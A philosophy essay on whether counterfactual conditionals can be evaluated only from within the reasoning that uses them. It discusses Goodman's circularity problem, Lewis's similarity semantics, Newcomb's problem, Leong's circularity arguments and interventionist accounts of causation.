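# Can counterfactuals be evaluated only from within the reasoning that uses them?

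## Counterfactuals, and four meanings of "only from within"

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case" or, about the past, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". A stock example is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit". The "if" clause is the antecedent, and the main clause is the consequent. People use counterfactuals when they look for causes, assign blame or make plans, and philosophers have built theories of causation, knowledge and free action on them. Stalnaker (1968), whose *A Theory of Conditionals* is one source of the standard account, noted a puzzle about them. Many counterfactuals are factual claims about possibilities that never came about, but an investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world.

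One response to the puzzle is that people can evaluate a counterfactual only from within the reasoning that uses it. That slogan could mean at least four things, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Telling them apart requires some logic and decision theory.

### Two ways of supposing

Compare two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
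- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept the sentence with "did". If Oswald acted alone, the sentence with "would have" is false, because without him there would have been no murder that day. The pair comes from Ernest Adams and opens the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Grammarians call the "did" sentence an indicative conditional and the "would have" sentence a subjunctive one. Counterfactuals are also commonly called subjunctive conditionals, which is arguably the better name because the antecedent need not be false. For example, a doctor who says "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have just the symptoms he has now" may be arguing that Jones did take it.

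Each mood goes with a different procedure for supposing something. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany got nuclear weapons in 1944. We suppose this indicatively by adding it to what we already believe and resolving the inconsistencies. Hitler used no such weapon, so we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. We suppose it subjunctively by imagining a history that matches the real one up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough to let the weapons programme succeed, and then follows the usual laws. In that history Hitler probably uses the bomb.

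The discussion from here on uses a simpler example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose she does not study, and fails. A classmate who has seen the results but does not know whether she studied can say "if she studied, she failed anyway". He can also say, without contradicting himself, "if she had studied, she would have passed".

### Why ordinary logic is not enough

Logic textbooks use the material conditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* traces to Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879. A material conditional "if A, C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case, so it is equivalent to "not A, or C". This does not work for counterfactuals, because a false antecedent makes the whole conditional true, whatever the consequent. Dohrn (2020), in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, illustrates the problem with Nelson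 Goodman's example of a piece of butter that has always been in the refrigerator. Read materially, "if I had heated it to 150 degrees, it would have melted" and "if I had heated it to 150 degrees, it would not have melted" are both true. Similarly, since the student did not study, it is materially true that if she studied she passed, and that if she studied she grew wings. The material conditional therefore can't help someone compare the results of actions they did not take, because it makes every conditional about such an action true, whatever result it names.

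A more promising idea is to add the antecedent to everything one knows and see what follows. But among the things one knows is that the antecedent is false, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement whatever. Start from "she studied and she did not study". Then:

1. She studied. (This is half of the starting point.)
2. She studied, or the moon is cheese. (A true statement remains true when one adds "or" and anything else.)
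3. The moon is cheese. (The other half of the starting point is that she did not study, which rules out the first option in step 2 and leaves only the second.)

The same three steps would let us derive any statement, not only the one about the moon. So anyone who supposes something contrary to fact has to give up some of what they know. Giving up only the statement that she did not study isn't enough, because they also know that her book stayed shut all evening and that her name is on the list of failures. In 1947, Goodman found that his best rule for deciding which facts to keep relied on further counterfactuals. The next section is about this difficulty.

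Stalnaker and David Lewis avoided listing facts one by one. Their tool is the possible world, a complete way that things might be, and they rank worlds by how close each one is to the world in which the conditional is up for assessment. Write *A* > *C* for "if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case", and Closest(*A*, *w*) for the worlds nearest to *w* among those where *A* is true. Then:

*A* > *C* is true at *w* if and only if *C* is true at every world in Closest(*A*, *w*).

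A counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, but Lewis allowed ties. Lewis also allowed worlds that get closer and closer without end, which requires a slightly longer formula. Both counted a counterfactual as true by default when its antecedent holds in no possible world. This causes trouble for impossible suppositions, which are discussed in a separate section.

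This condition removes the contradiction, because "she did not study" is false in the nearest worlds where the student studies. It also explains why adding to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false, which cannot happen with a material conditional. "If she had studied, she would have passed" can be true while "if she had studied and then overslept, she would have passed" is false, because the worlds where she also oversleeps are less close to the actual one. The formula does not specify how to rank worlds by closeness. Lewis ranked them by overall similarity, but there is a long dispute over which respects matter and how much each should count, which a later section covers.

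### What an action would bring about

The student's decision shows why this matters to anyone with a choice to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a bad argument that she might give herself. Either she will pass or she will not. If she will pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she will not, it is also wasted effort. So she should not study. The mistake is to treat the result as given when it depends on what she does. In Schwarz's version of the case, passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun −2. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. An expected utility is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6,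 so she should study.

But the "if" in "confident of passing if she studies" can be indicative or subjunctive. An evidential decision theorist reads it as indicative and asks, for each action, how good the outlook is supposing she learns that she does it. A causal decision theorist reads it as subjunctive and asks what would happen if she did it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person facing a major decision asks the causal theorist's question about every option, and they call the propositions that answer it counterfactuals. For the student, the two questions have the same answer, since studying is a sign of passing because it is a cause of passing.

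The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which an act is evidence of an outcome it does not cause, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

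| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right. On the evidential calculation, as Schwarz works it out, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. One box wins easily. The causal theorist replies that the money is in the opaque box by now or it isn't, and nothing the agent does will move it. If the probability that it is there is *p*, then one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and both are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Both boxes win by a thousand dollars whatever *p* is. Stalnaker proposed the change that produces this result in a letter to Lewis in 1972: weight each outcome by the probability of the counterfactual "if I did this, that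 would be the case", where the evidential theorist uses the probability of the outcome given the act. (Lewis later wrote a version of causal decision theory whose formula contains no counterfactuals. He put the facts about what depends causally on the act into the description of the possible states of the world.)

Both camps find their answer obvious, and Schwarz reports no consensus after more than fifty years. Those who favour one box point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Those who favour both imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent already knows the advice and might as well follow it. They reply that the rich one-boxers had a better pair of options,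 and that each would have been $1,000 richer for taking both. A causal theorist can even grant that it pays to become, in advance, the kind of person who takes one box, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake when the moment comes.

The two sides agree on the money, the odds and the order of events. They disagree about which meaning of "if" should guide a choice, and each side uses its own meaning when it claims that its rule does better. To settle the dispute by results, we would first have to decide how to count the results of choices that nobody made.

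### Four theses

The slogan "only from within" has four meanings. We can distinguish them with the earlier claim that the student who did not study would have passed if she had.

Circularity of concept is the thesis that nobody can explain what a counterfactual is without using counterfactuals. Her tutor might hold it because he thinks that any paraphrase of "she would have passed" brings back the "would have" somewhere, perhaps in the word "close". He can still believe that the claim is true, and true for everyone, just as a person with no definition of "yellow" can be right that lemons are yellow. He can defend his way of judging such things by citing its record, since he has forecast for years who would pass and the forecasts came true. Whether an appeal to a record is free of counterfactuals is open to dispute, but he can consistently believe that it is. He can also believe that studying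 was a real possibility for her whether or not she ever considered it.

Relativity of truth is the thesis that a counterfactual is true or false only relative to a framework, which is whatever determines how to work out the supposition, such as a language, a causal model or a body of beliefs. In W. V. Quine's classic example, we suppose that Caesar was in command in the Korean War and ask whether he would have used the atom bomb or catapults. The answer depends on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or the weapons he knew. Whether the student would have passed if she had studied can also depend on what we hold fixed. Suppose she opens a book only when she is in a panic, and does badly in exams when she panics. If we hold her temperament fixed and ask what would have got her to study, she fails. If we hold the whole evening fixed up to the moment she sits down at her desk, she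 passes. Most theorists accept that context matters to this extent, and this is not relativity if there is one right answer once it is clear what the speaker meant. The relativist says that there is no further fact about which of the two to hold fixed.

Relativism of this kind doesn't make counterfactuals circular. Each method of working out the supposition could be defined entirely in terms of actual facts and laws. Similarly, "it is noon" is true in one time zone and false in another, but we can still define noon. A relativist may also choose a method for its record of past predictions, and may think that the student's alternatives were available for any onlooker to consider.

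Circularity of justification is the thesis that one can defend a way of evaluating counterfactuals only by reasoning that uses counterfactuals. For example, someone might ask why we shouldn't rank worlds so that the exam hall burns down in the nearest ones where the student opens her book. The natural reply is that a student who planned by that ranking would make bad decisions, which is itself a counterfactual. Chris Leong gave the argument a general form in a 2021 essay, *The Nature of Counterfactuals*. Suppose an agent treats some set of worlds, W, as the possible ones and bases its decisions on them. To check whether W was a sensible choice, it imagines agents that rely on other sets and compares how they would all fare. But it can only imagine how they would fare in the worlds in W, so W comes out best except in rare cases.

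Even if Leong is right about that, there could still be a good definition of closeness with no counterfactual in it, and one ranking that is correct for everyone. The alternatives could even exist just as our world does, as Lewis held. People would then have the right method but only a circular defence of it. They are in roughly the same position with memory, since any check on past memories relies on remembering something. Leong also places counterfactuals in the map that people make of the world, not in the world itself, and suggests that they may be a primitive notion. The argument about W does not establish either of these further claims.

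Another thesis is that alternatives, which counterfactuals describe, exist only from the standpoint of a deliberator, someone who is choosing and for whom several actions are open. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) says that a person can arrive at a view of their own future by prediction, which rests on evidence of what is likely, or by decision, which rests on reasons for acting. A neuroscientist who could read from the student's brain that she will not study would see one future, while she, still deciding how to spend the evening, would see two. Someone might hold that the future in which she studies exists only in her deliberation, and that nothing outside it corresponds to the word "could".

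Even so, the neuroscientist and the student can agree about what would happen if she studied. That depends on the exam paper and on how much she can memorise in a night. He can work it out as well as she can, from the same facts and laws and by a method they both trust because it has worked before, even though he thinks there is no chance she will study. On this view, her standpoint determines which suppositions count as options for her, and the facts about the exam determine what follows from each.

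## The case that counterfactuals presuppose counterfactuals

### Goodman's match

A dry, well-made match lies in its box in a room with plenty of oxygen, and nobody strikes it. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" seems true. Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, asked what makes it true. He treated a counterfactual as a compressed argument in which we derive the consequent from the antecedent, some true statements about the circumstances, and some laws of nature. He then had to explain which true statements we may add and what a law is. His attempt to explain the first became circular.

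We can't add every true statement, because "nobody struck the match" is one of them. We could instead add only true statements that are compatible with the antecedent, meaning that the two together do not lead by law to a contradiction. Chateaubriand (2011), in *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals*, explains why this attempt of Goodman's fails. Suppose that Jones is in neither of the two Carolinas. Then "Jones is not in South Carolina" is true, and it is compatible with his being somewhere in the Carolinas. So we may add it and conclude that if he were in the Carolinas, he would be in North Carolina. But "Jones is not in North Carolina" is also true, and adding it instead gives the conclusion that he would be in South Carolina. Goodman therefore required that no other permitted statement lead to the opposite conclusion, which makes both claims about Jones false.

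The match example is a problem for this version too. The match did not light, which is compatible with someone striking it, since a damp match can fail to light when struck. It is a law of nature that a dry, well-made match lights when someone strikes it in oxygen. So if we suppose that someone struck the match, and keep the facts that it was well made, that there was oxygen and that it did not light, we can derive that it was not dry. The rule therefore supports "if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry" just as well as it supports "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit".

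Obviously we should keep the dryness and give up the fact that the match stayed unlit. Goodman's reason was that a struck match would still have been dry but would not have stayed unlit. He called a statement *S* cotenable with an antecedent *A* when the antecedent would not have made it false. In the notation for counterfactuals:

*S* is cotenable with *A* if and only if "*A* > not-*S*" is false.

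But "*A* > not-*S*" is itself a counterfactual. To show that the match would have lit, we have to keep the fact that it was dry, so we must first show that striking it would not have made it damp. To show that, we have to rule out keeping the fact that it stayed unlit, which requires first showing that it would have lit.

The opposite pair of answers is equally consistent. Someone could insist that the match would have been damp if struck. He refuses to hold its dryness fixed, so he has no grounds for saying that it would have lit. He therefore holds fixed the fact that it stayed unlit, and derives that it would have been damp. Goodman's definition allows his answers as well as ours. We need some prior opinion about what striking does to matches to choose between them.

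In 1957 the logician W. T. Parry tried to break the circle by looking for a test for facts that doesn't use "would". He first showed that Goodman's rule had a problem even before cotenability was added. "Either nobody struck the match or it did not light" is true and compatible with the match being struck. Together with the antecedent, it implies that the match did not light. Since Goodman had banned counterfactuals that face a permitted argument for the opposite conclusion, the ordinary claim that the match would have lit if struck comes out false. Goodman replied by excluding statements that follow from the falsity of the antecedent. Chateaubriand shows that this doesn't help, because we can attach an irrelevant truth, such as the date of Socrates' death, and the combined statement no longer follows from the antecedent's falsity.

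Parry proposed a better rule. When we suppose that Jones is in the Carolinas, we set aside where he actually is, so we should not keep any information about his actual location. This rule contains no counterfactual. Goodman objected that it covers only suppositions about location and that "about" is very fuzzy. Parry's formal version also fails, because it lets us keep some statements that plainly carry information about where Jones is. If he is actually in South Dakota, for example, we can keep the statement that he is in a state north of South Carolina, which would put him in North Carolina. We can also keep the statement that he is in a state with "South" in its name, which would put him in South Carolina.

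Chateaubriand concludes that this defeats the formal rule but not necessarily the informal idea behind it. He is surprised that Goodman never asks what separates legitimate background information from illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now expect the context of a conversation to play a large part in separating them, but they find it hard to say exactly how. The series of failed definitions is some reason to expect the next one to fail, but nobody has proved that every definition must.

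### Why nobody expects the world to explode

In a 2021 essay, Chris Leong locates the circularity in how we choose between counterfactuals rather than in what they mean. He asks why agents don't construct crazy ones. Before publishing the essay, for example, he could have expected the world to explode if he did, or filled in the future with random events. In his view, we avoid such counterfactuals because we think an agent who relied on them would do badly, and he doubts that the reason is aesthetic.

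As his argument about the set W showed, however, an agent can judge this only over worlds it already treats as possible. Leong considers whether we could instead compare a single world with a fixed standard, and answers that we can't produce the standard without imagining a different world. So an agent that believes in only two possibilities, this world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, is in the same position as the man with the damp match, whose answers support each other just as ours do.

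One reader of the essay objected that an agent that knows its knowledge is limited has no reason to rank its own set of possibilities first. People accept correction from experts about what can and cannot happen. This is a fair objection to the claim that an agent will always reaffirm what it already believes. Leong could answer that the agent listens to experts because, in the worlds it takes seriously, agents who listen to experts do better. The reasoning would still be circular, but the circle would now include the agent's trust in experts.

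Leong concludes that possibility is part of the frame that people bring to the world, and he compares his view with Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that some features of experience, such as space, time and causation, come from the way human minds interpret the world, and that we can't step outside that interpretation. He thought this let us know some things about the world before we had any evidence. Leong thinks this goes too far, because Einstein's theory of relativity revised ideas about space and time that Kant had placed beyond revision. So Leong allows evidence to change our starting assumptions, and he relies on a defence of circular reasoning by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also says that counterfactuals aren't purely a human invention, because evolution shaped our idea of them in a way that grounds it in reality.

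### The 2022 dilemma

The following year Leong offered a prize for the best essay on the circularity of counterfactuals. In his announcement, *$1000 USD prize* (2022), he argued as follows:

1. David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours is absurd. So counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction.
2. They may be an inevitable part of how we make sense of the world. In that case the only way to understand them is to "look out through them" and describe what we see as precisely as we can.
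3. Or they may be a somewhat arbitrary system that we adopted to get around in the world. In that case we justify the system by imagining that we adopt various frameworks and noticing which would be useful in a wide range of circumstances. This uses counterfactuals twice, once for the frameworks and once for the circumstances.
4. In both cases we can't characterise counterfactuals unless we already have the concept.

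The first step is unjustified, because one can reject Lewis's possibilities without thinking that counterfactuals are a construction. Many philosophers believe in possibilities more modest than his.

The second step depends on what it means to look through something. People who study eyesight have to use their eyes to read their instruments, but their theory is about lenses and nerve cells and need not include the concept "looks like". In the same way, we might use counterfactual thinking to find a theory that explains counterfactuals without using the concept. Leong needs the stronger claim that the concept will appear in the finished theory. The fact that counterfactual thinking is built into us doesn't support that claim, though Goodman's failures give it some support.

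The third step is about how we would defend a system of counterfactuals, while the conclusion is about what we need in order to understand one. Leong noticed this gap and answered it in a footnote. He says that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but would not understand what they were doing, and that we couldn't even describe the manipulation without saying things like "if given string of symbols s, do y". He adds that counterfactuals are a system for performing well in a variety of circumstances, so their usefulness across circumstances is more than a justification for them.

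The point about symbols has some merit. Suppose a machine contains a table that pairs each possible input with an output. The table is an actual object, and we can list its contents without using "would". But most of the inputs will never arrive. To say that the machine follows the table for those inputs too is to say what it would do, just as calling a glass fragile means that it would break if dropped. So a full description of anything that follows rules probably does include counterfactuals. Even so, this is a fact about describing reasoners. The match's chemistry is the reason it might have lit, and we can describe that chemistry without describing anyone's reasoning about it.

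Leong's exchange with one commenter on the announcement produced a better example. A scientist can refute the theory that heavier things fall faster by dropping two weights and seeing them land together, and she doesn't need a counterfactual to do so. But we also call theories falsifiable when nobody has run the experiment, meaning that a certain result would refute them. The commenter thought this required agents who could have done otherwise. Leong replied that it requires only the counterfactual "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", which can be true even if the history of the universe made it impossible for him to run the experiment. So his position does not rest on free will or on the deliberator's standpoint.

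### Raw and augmented reality

Leong distinguishes raw reality, the world as it actually is, from augmented reality, which adds the counterfactuals we construct. He assumes determinism and gives the example of a student with an exam. Raw reality contains one course of events, which already includes whether she studies and whether she passes. Her result is settled partly because her studying is settled. She has no choice to make there, because she does only one thing. Augmented reality contains two courses of events. She studies and passes in one, and goes to the beach and fails in the other. A procedure that picks the best option needs both of these courses of events.

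In these terms, the argument that studying is wasted effort assigns the one result in raw reality to both options in augmented reality.

Leong uses the distinction to defend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that we construct the alternatives ourselves, so they need not all share the actual past. A story in which an agent whose nature is to take both boxes takes only one at the last moment is inconsistent with the laws that govern the agent. To make it consistent, we have to change the agent's earlier nature, and then the predictor makes a different prediction. The choice still doesn't cause the prediction, because causes run forwards within each story and we work backwards only when we write it.

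A causal decision theorist constructs the alternative story by holding the prediction fixed and adding a small break in the agent's history. Leong instead changes the past, because he thinks an inconsistent story could not have happened. His opponents can reply that we learn nothing about what this choice would bring about from a story with a different past. We can't settle the matter by looking for the alternative in the world, because raw reality contains only what the agent in fact did. Leong says he has no complete theory of how to construct the alternatives.

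One reader suggested that we could do without counterfactuals by staying in raw reality and calculating which kind of agent ends up with the million dollars. Leong answered that considering several kinds of agent in the same situation already introduces counterfactuals, because only one of the stories is true. His answer is convincing if one agent faces the predictor once. If thousands of people have played the game, a bookkeeper can tally their winnings without imagining anything. But when she uses the tally to advise the next player, she assumes that if he made a given choice, he would do as well as the earlier players who made it.

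### Two ways to live with a circle

Philosophers of causation have worked on a similar circle for longer. Many people find it natural to think that if C causes E, we can change E by changing C. But changing C means causing it to change, so this explanation of "cause" relies on the concept it is meant to explain. The explanation also needs counterfactuals. Friction between continental plates causes earthquakes even though nobody moves the plates, so the explanation has to be about what would happen if someone did.

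Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid this circularity in 1993. As James Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, they said that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. For example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but if an agent decides to turn the needle by hand, a storm is no more likely than before. So Menzies and Price say that A causes B if B is more probable on the supposition that an agent freely chose A than without that supposition.

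The definition still contains the phrase "bring about", which sounds causal. Menzies and Price answered that we learn what the phrase means from experience, not from a definition. From an early age we do one thing and thereby achieve another, and they think this experience requires no causal concept. So they deny that their account is circular.

Woodward argues that we can't use free action to define causation without presupposing it. Suppose an experimenter watches the air pressure and freely chooses to turn a barometer's needle down whenever the pressure falls. The needle still predicts storms, though it doesn't cause them. Or suppose a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, and they get better because being treated cheers them up. Recovery then goes with taking the drug, though the drug doesn't cause it. To rule out such cases, we have to say that the action must not be linked to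 the outcome by some other causal route, and that condition itself refers to causation.

The same circularity also arises for causes that nobody can manipulate, such as those of earthquakes. Menzies and Price say that we can speak of such causes when they resemble, in their intrinsic and non-causal features, something that people can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model of the plates. Woodward points out that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size. The model therefore has to resemble the plates in its causal features. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) raises a related objection to Price's later work, which describes the rules by which people use causal language. The objection is that our experience as agents can't account for all the conditions under which we talk about causes.

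Woodward's own account is still circular. He replaces the free act with an intervention, which is a change to A such that B changes, if at all, only through A. For example, a coin toss that decides who gets a drug is an intervention on the drug, provided that the toss has no other effect on recovery. The doctor's cheering treatment is not an intervention on the drug alone, because it affects recovery in another way. An intervention doesn't have to be a human action. On this account, A causes B if some possible intervention on A would change B, but "intervention" is itself a causal term.

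This circular account is informative because we can use it to test a causal claim without already knowing whether the claim is true. To decide whether the coin toss is an intervention, we need to know how it affects who takes the drug and whether it affects recovery in any other way. We don't need to know whether the drug affects recovery, which we find out by tossing the coin and watching the patients. We use some causal knowledge to get more. Woodward (2023), in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, adds that the circularity of his account seems to contribute essentially to the differences between it and Lewis's. Lewis makes an antecedent true by putting a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws, into an otherwise similar history. Woodward thinks it is unclear how to decide, without causal information, where the miracle should go.

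Someone with no causal knowledge could not start this process. In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014) suggest that such a person could first learn some causes by acting, as Menzies and Price describe. On Gijsbers and de Bruin's proposal, most of this knowledge remains true when restated in Woodward's terms, and the person can then use it to recognise interventions. They add that children seem to develop causal reasoning in about this order.

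Critics have questioned the phrase "possible intervention" in Woodward's theory of causation. Michael Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, distinguishes three readings of the theory and argues that even the best falls well short of what its supporters want. Strandin argues that the theory looks like an analysis of the concept of causation but fails as one because it is circular, and he proposes restating it so that nobody mistakes it for an analysis. He also finds "possible intervention" ambiguous. This matters because asking which interventions are possible means asking what could have happened, which is what we wanted to understand in the first place.

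Marcellesi considers two ways of defining the phrase. We could let the laws of nature determine which interventions count. But then, he says, there is little reason to prefer Woodward's theory to accounts that explain causation in terms of laws and avoid the circle. Or we could let the causal model of the situation determine it. Marcellesi argues that this makes the circle vicious, and a causal model does already include which variables directly cause which.

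Goodman's circle, by contrast, comes straight back to the claim about the match that he started with. But if we have already learned from other matches that striking does not make them damp, we can keep the dryness of this one and conclude that it would have lit. We have then learned one counterfactual from others, as Woodward learns one causal claim from others, though we haven't defined "would".

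### Does a circle make counterfactuals depend on us?

Even if Leong is right that nobody can explain counterfactuals without using them, comparison with other concepts suggests that what would have happened need not depend on how we think.

An explanation of colour can be circular without making colour depend on people. On one familiar account, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. This account uses the word "red" to explain redness, and it also makes redness depend on human responses. Menzies and Price compare causation to colour for this reason. But the dependence comes from the mention of people, not from the repetition of "red". We could also say that a thing is yellow if it has the colour that ripe lemons have. This explanation is circular too, since it uses the concept of colour, but it doesn't mention observers.

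Probability is a harder case for anyone who wants to infer dependence on us from circularity, because here the view that probability is independent of us has the trouble with circularity. Some people think that a coin's chance of landing heads is a physical fact about the coin and how someone tosses it. They may explain a chance of one half by saying that about half of a long series of tosses would be heads. But a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, so they have to add that this is very improbable, which uses the concept they were explaining. Other people think that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and they can explain it by the bets that the person would accept. This explanation uses a counterfactual but not the concept of probability.

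We can't explain the logical "if" without using it or some equivalent either. To teach the rule that takes us from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C", we have to say something like "if you have both of these, you may write down the third". Few people conclude from this that an argument's validity depends on who is reading it. Some philosophers do think that logic is a matter of convention, but they need a separate argument for this. A commenter on Leong's announcement made a broader point: any proposition leads to a circle if we keep asking what grounds it, so counterfactuals aren't special. If that is right, the circle gives us no more reason to doubt the independence of counterfactuals than that of anything else we believe.

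The way people disagree also provides some evidence for the other side. *Counterfactuals and Grue* compares counterfactuals with "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. People who adopt odd definitions like this one need not disagree with us about any fact. But if someone denies that a certain star would collapse into a black hole if it were twice as massive, we disagree about the star. Anyone who thinks that counterfactuals depend on us has to explain why the disagreement about the star isn't just a difference in how we use words. Leong gives part of an explanation. He thinks that evolution tied our counterfactuals to reality, but he doesn't say to which features of it.

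Georg Henrik von Wright defended an earlier version of the idea that causes are things we can manipulate to bring about their effects. In 1971 he argued that the *concept* of causation presupposes the concept of freedom, because we come to understand cause and effect through the idea of doing things. But he thought it misleading to say that causation itself presupposes freedom. Someone can likewise hold that the concept of a counterfactual presupposes the concept of freedom and still think that the match would have lit in a world where nobody had ever made a choice.

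Leong first rejects Lewis's worlds and infers that counterfactuals are partly a human construction. He concludes that they depend on us before he mentions any circle. So the argument for dependence needs a reason to think that, without Lewis's other worlds, nothing in the world could make a counterfactual true.

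## The case that facts about the world settle them

Lewis believed that other possible worlds exist in the same way as ours. Some have inhabitants, who are right to call their own world the actual one, much as everyone is right to call the place where they stand "here". On this view, a claim about what President Nixon could have done is a claim about his counterparts, people in other worlds who resemble him.

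The more common view is that possible worlds are real but abstract. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. The dials show one of them, and the other 9,999 are ways the dials could be set. Their number follows from the dials, so nobody made them up, and we can count them without believing in 9,999 more locks. If 4071 is the right combination, then "if the dials had been set to 4071, the lock would have opened" is true because of the shape of the metal inside the one lock that exists.

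The theory of closeness works with populated worlds like Lewis's or with "ersatz" ones, such as mathematical constructions. Lewis (1979) said in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that the choice didn't matter for his purposes. The worlds supply the possibilities, and facts about our own world help determine which of them are close to it. Dohrn notes that for Stalnaker these include facts beyond what we know or believe. If Goodman's match was damp without anyone noticing, striking it would not have lit it, even if everyone believes it would have. So we can reject Lewis's populated worlds, as Leong does, and still think that people discover what would have happened and can be wrong about it. A realist will find it harder to show that closeness isn't itself a human standard.

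### Nixon's button

In 1973, Lewis first proposed that we judge closeness by our everyday sense of how similar two things are overall. Kit Fine raised a problem for this in 1975. Suppose that Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, that he never pressed it, and that there will never be a nuclear war. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" still seems true. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails is far more like ours than one in which the missiles destroy civilisation. Everyday similarity therefore makes the sentence false.

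Lewis replied by comparing several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the button and the missiles work perfectly, that nobody can stop the attack, and that the actual laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. A world that shares our past up to the moment Nixon presses the button must then contain a miracle.

| What happens | Breaches of our laws | Match with the actual world |
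|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small breach | Perfect until just before he presses it |
| He presses the button and everything obeys our laws | None | Never perfect, however far back we look |
| The neurons fire and he presses the button, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small breaches | Perfect until just before he presses it, then only approximate |
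| The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of what he did | One small breach and one enormous one | Perfect before the episode and again soon after it |

The lawful world differs from ours at every moment of its history, because two deterministic worlds with the same laws are either always alike or never alike. If it were the closest world, we could hardly ever tell which counterfactuals were true, since we would know almost nothing about its past. In the world where only the signal vanishes, Nixon still leaves a fingerprint on the button, a tape still records the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. Removing all these traces would take a different violation of law for each kind.

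To get the right answer about the war, the ranking has to put the world with the war closest. Lewis concluded that it has these priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid large and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local breaches.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things we care about.

The complete cover-up fails on the first priority, and the lawful world fails on the second. The world with the vanishing signal fails on the third, because it needs an extra breach of the laws of nature and gains only an approximate resemblance to our peaceful future.

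Nothing in this list refers to the past or the future, yet in the closest world the past stays as it was and the future changes. Lewis's explanation is that, because events leave so many traces, a small breach is enough for a history to depart from ours, but an enormous one is needed for it to rejoin ours. He thought that in a world containing a single atom, leaving and rejoining would be equally easy, and the past would have no such independence. He did not simply stipulate that the past stays fixed, because he wanted to leave room for cases such as time travel, and because a rule about dates would not help evaluate "if kangaroos had no tails".

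This helps the realist, because it means a general fact about our surroundings explains why the future depends on what we do now and the past does not. But Elga challenges this explanation on physical grounds in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, and Dohrn lists Elga's cases among the counterexamples to Lewis's claim that leaving the actual course of history is easier than rejoining it.

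### Was the ranking fitted to our judgements?

Lewis said that we must use what we know about counterfactuals to find the right similarity relation, not the other way around. This invites the objection that he built our opinions about counterfactuals into the relation and then derived them from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bowie argued that a system of weights complex enough to match our judgements can't have an independent, non-circular justification. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, adds that a reverse-engineered method will give wrong answers wherever our intuitions are unreliable, and that it doesn't explain why its answers should matter to someone making a decision.

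Lewis's priorities also don't fit our judgments perfectly. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true. To get this result, we have to keep the outcome of the toss the same in the world where you bet. But that world no longer matches ours perfectly, and the fourth priority gives little or no weight to the particular facts it still shares with ours. Lewis knew of this kind of case, which comes from Sidney Morgenbesser, and admitted that he didn't know why such similarities seem to count in some examples and not in others.

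A realist can reply that we use our judgements to find out which relation the word "would" expresses, but that those judgements don't determine whether the relation holds. Chemists worked out what gold is by examining samples that people already called gold, but whether a ring is gold doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. Similarly, if a rat had chewed through the cable under Nixon's desk, the sentence about the war would be false no matter how many people believed it.

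I find this convincing about truth, but it leaves the choice of relation unexplained.

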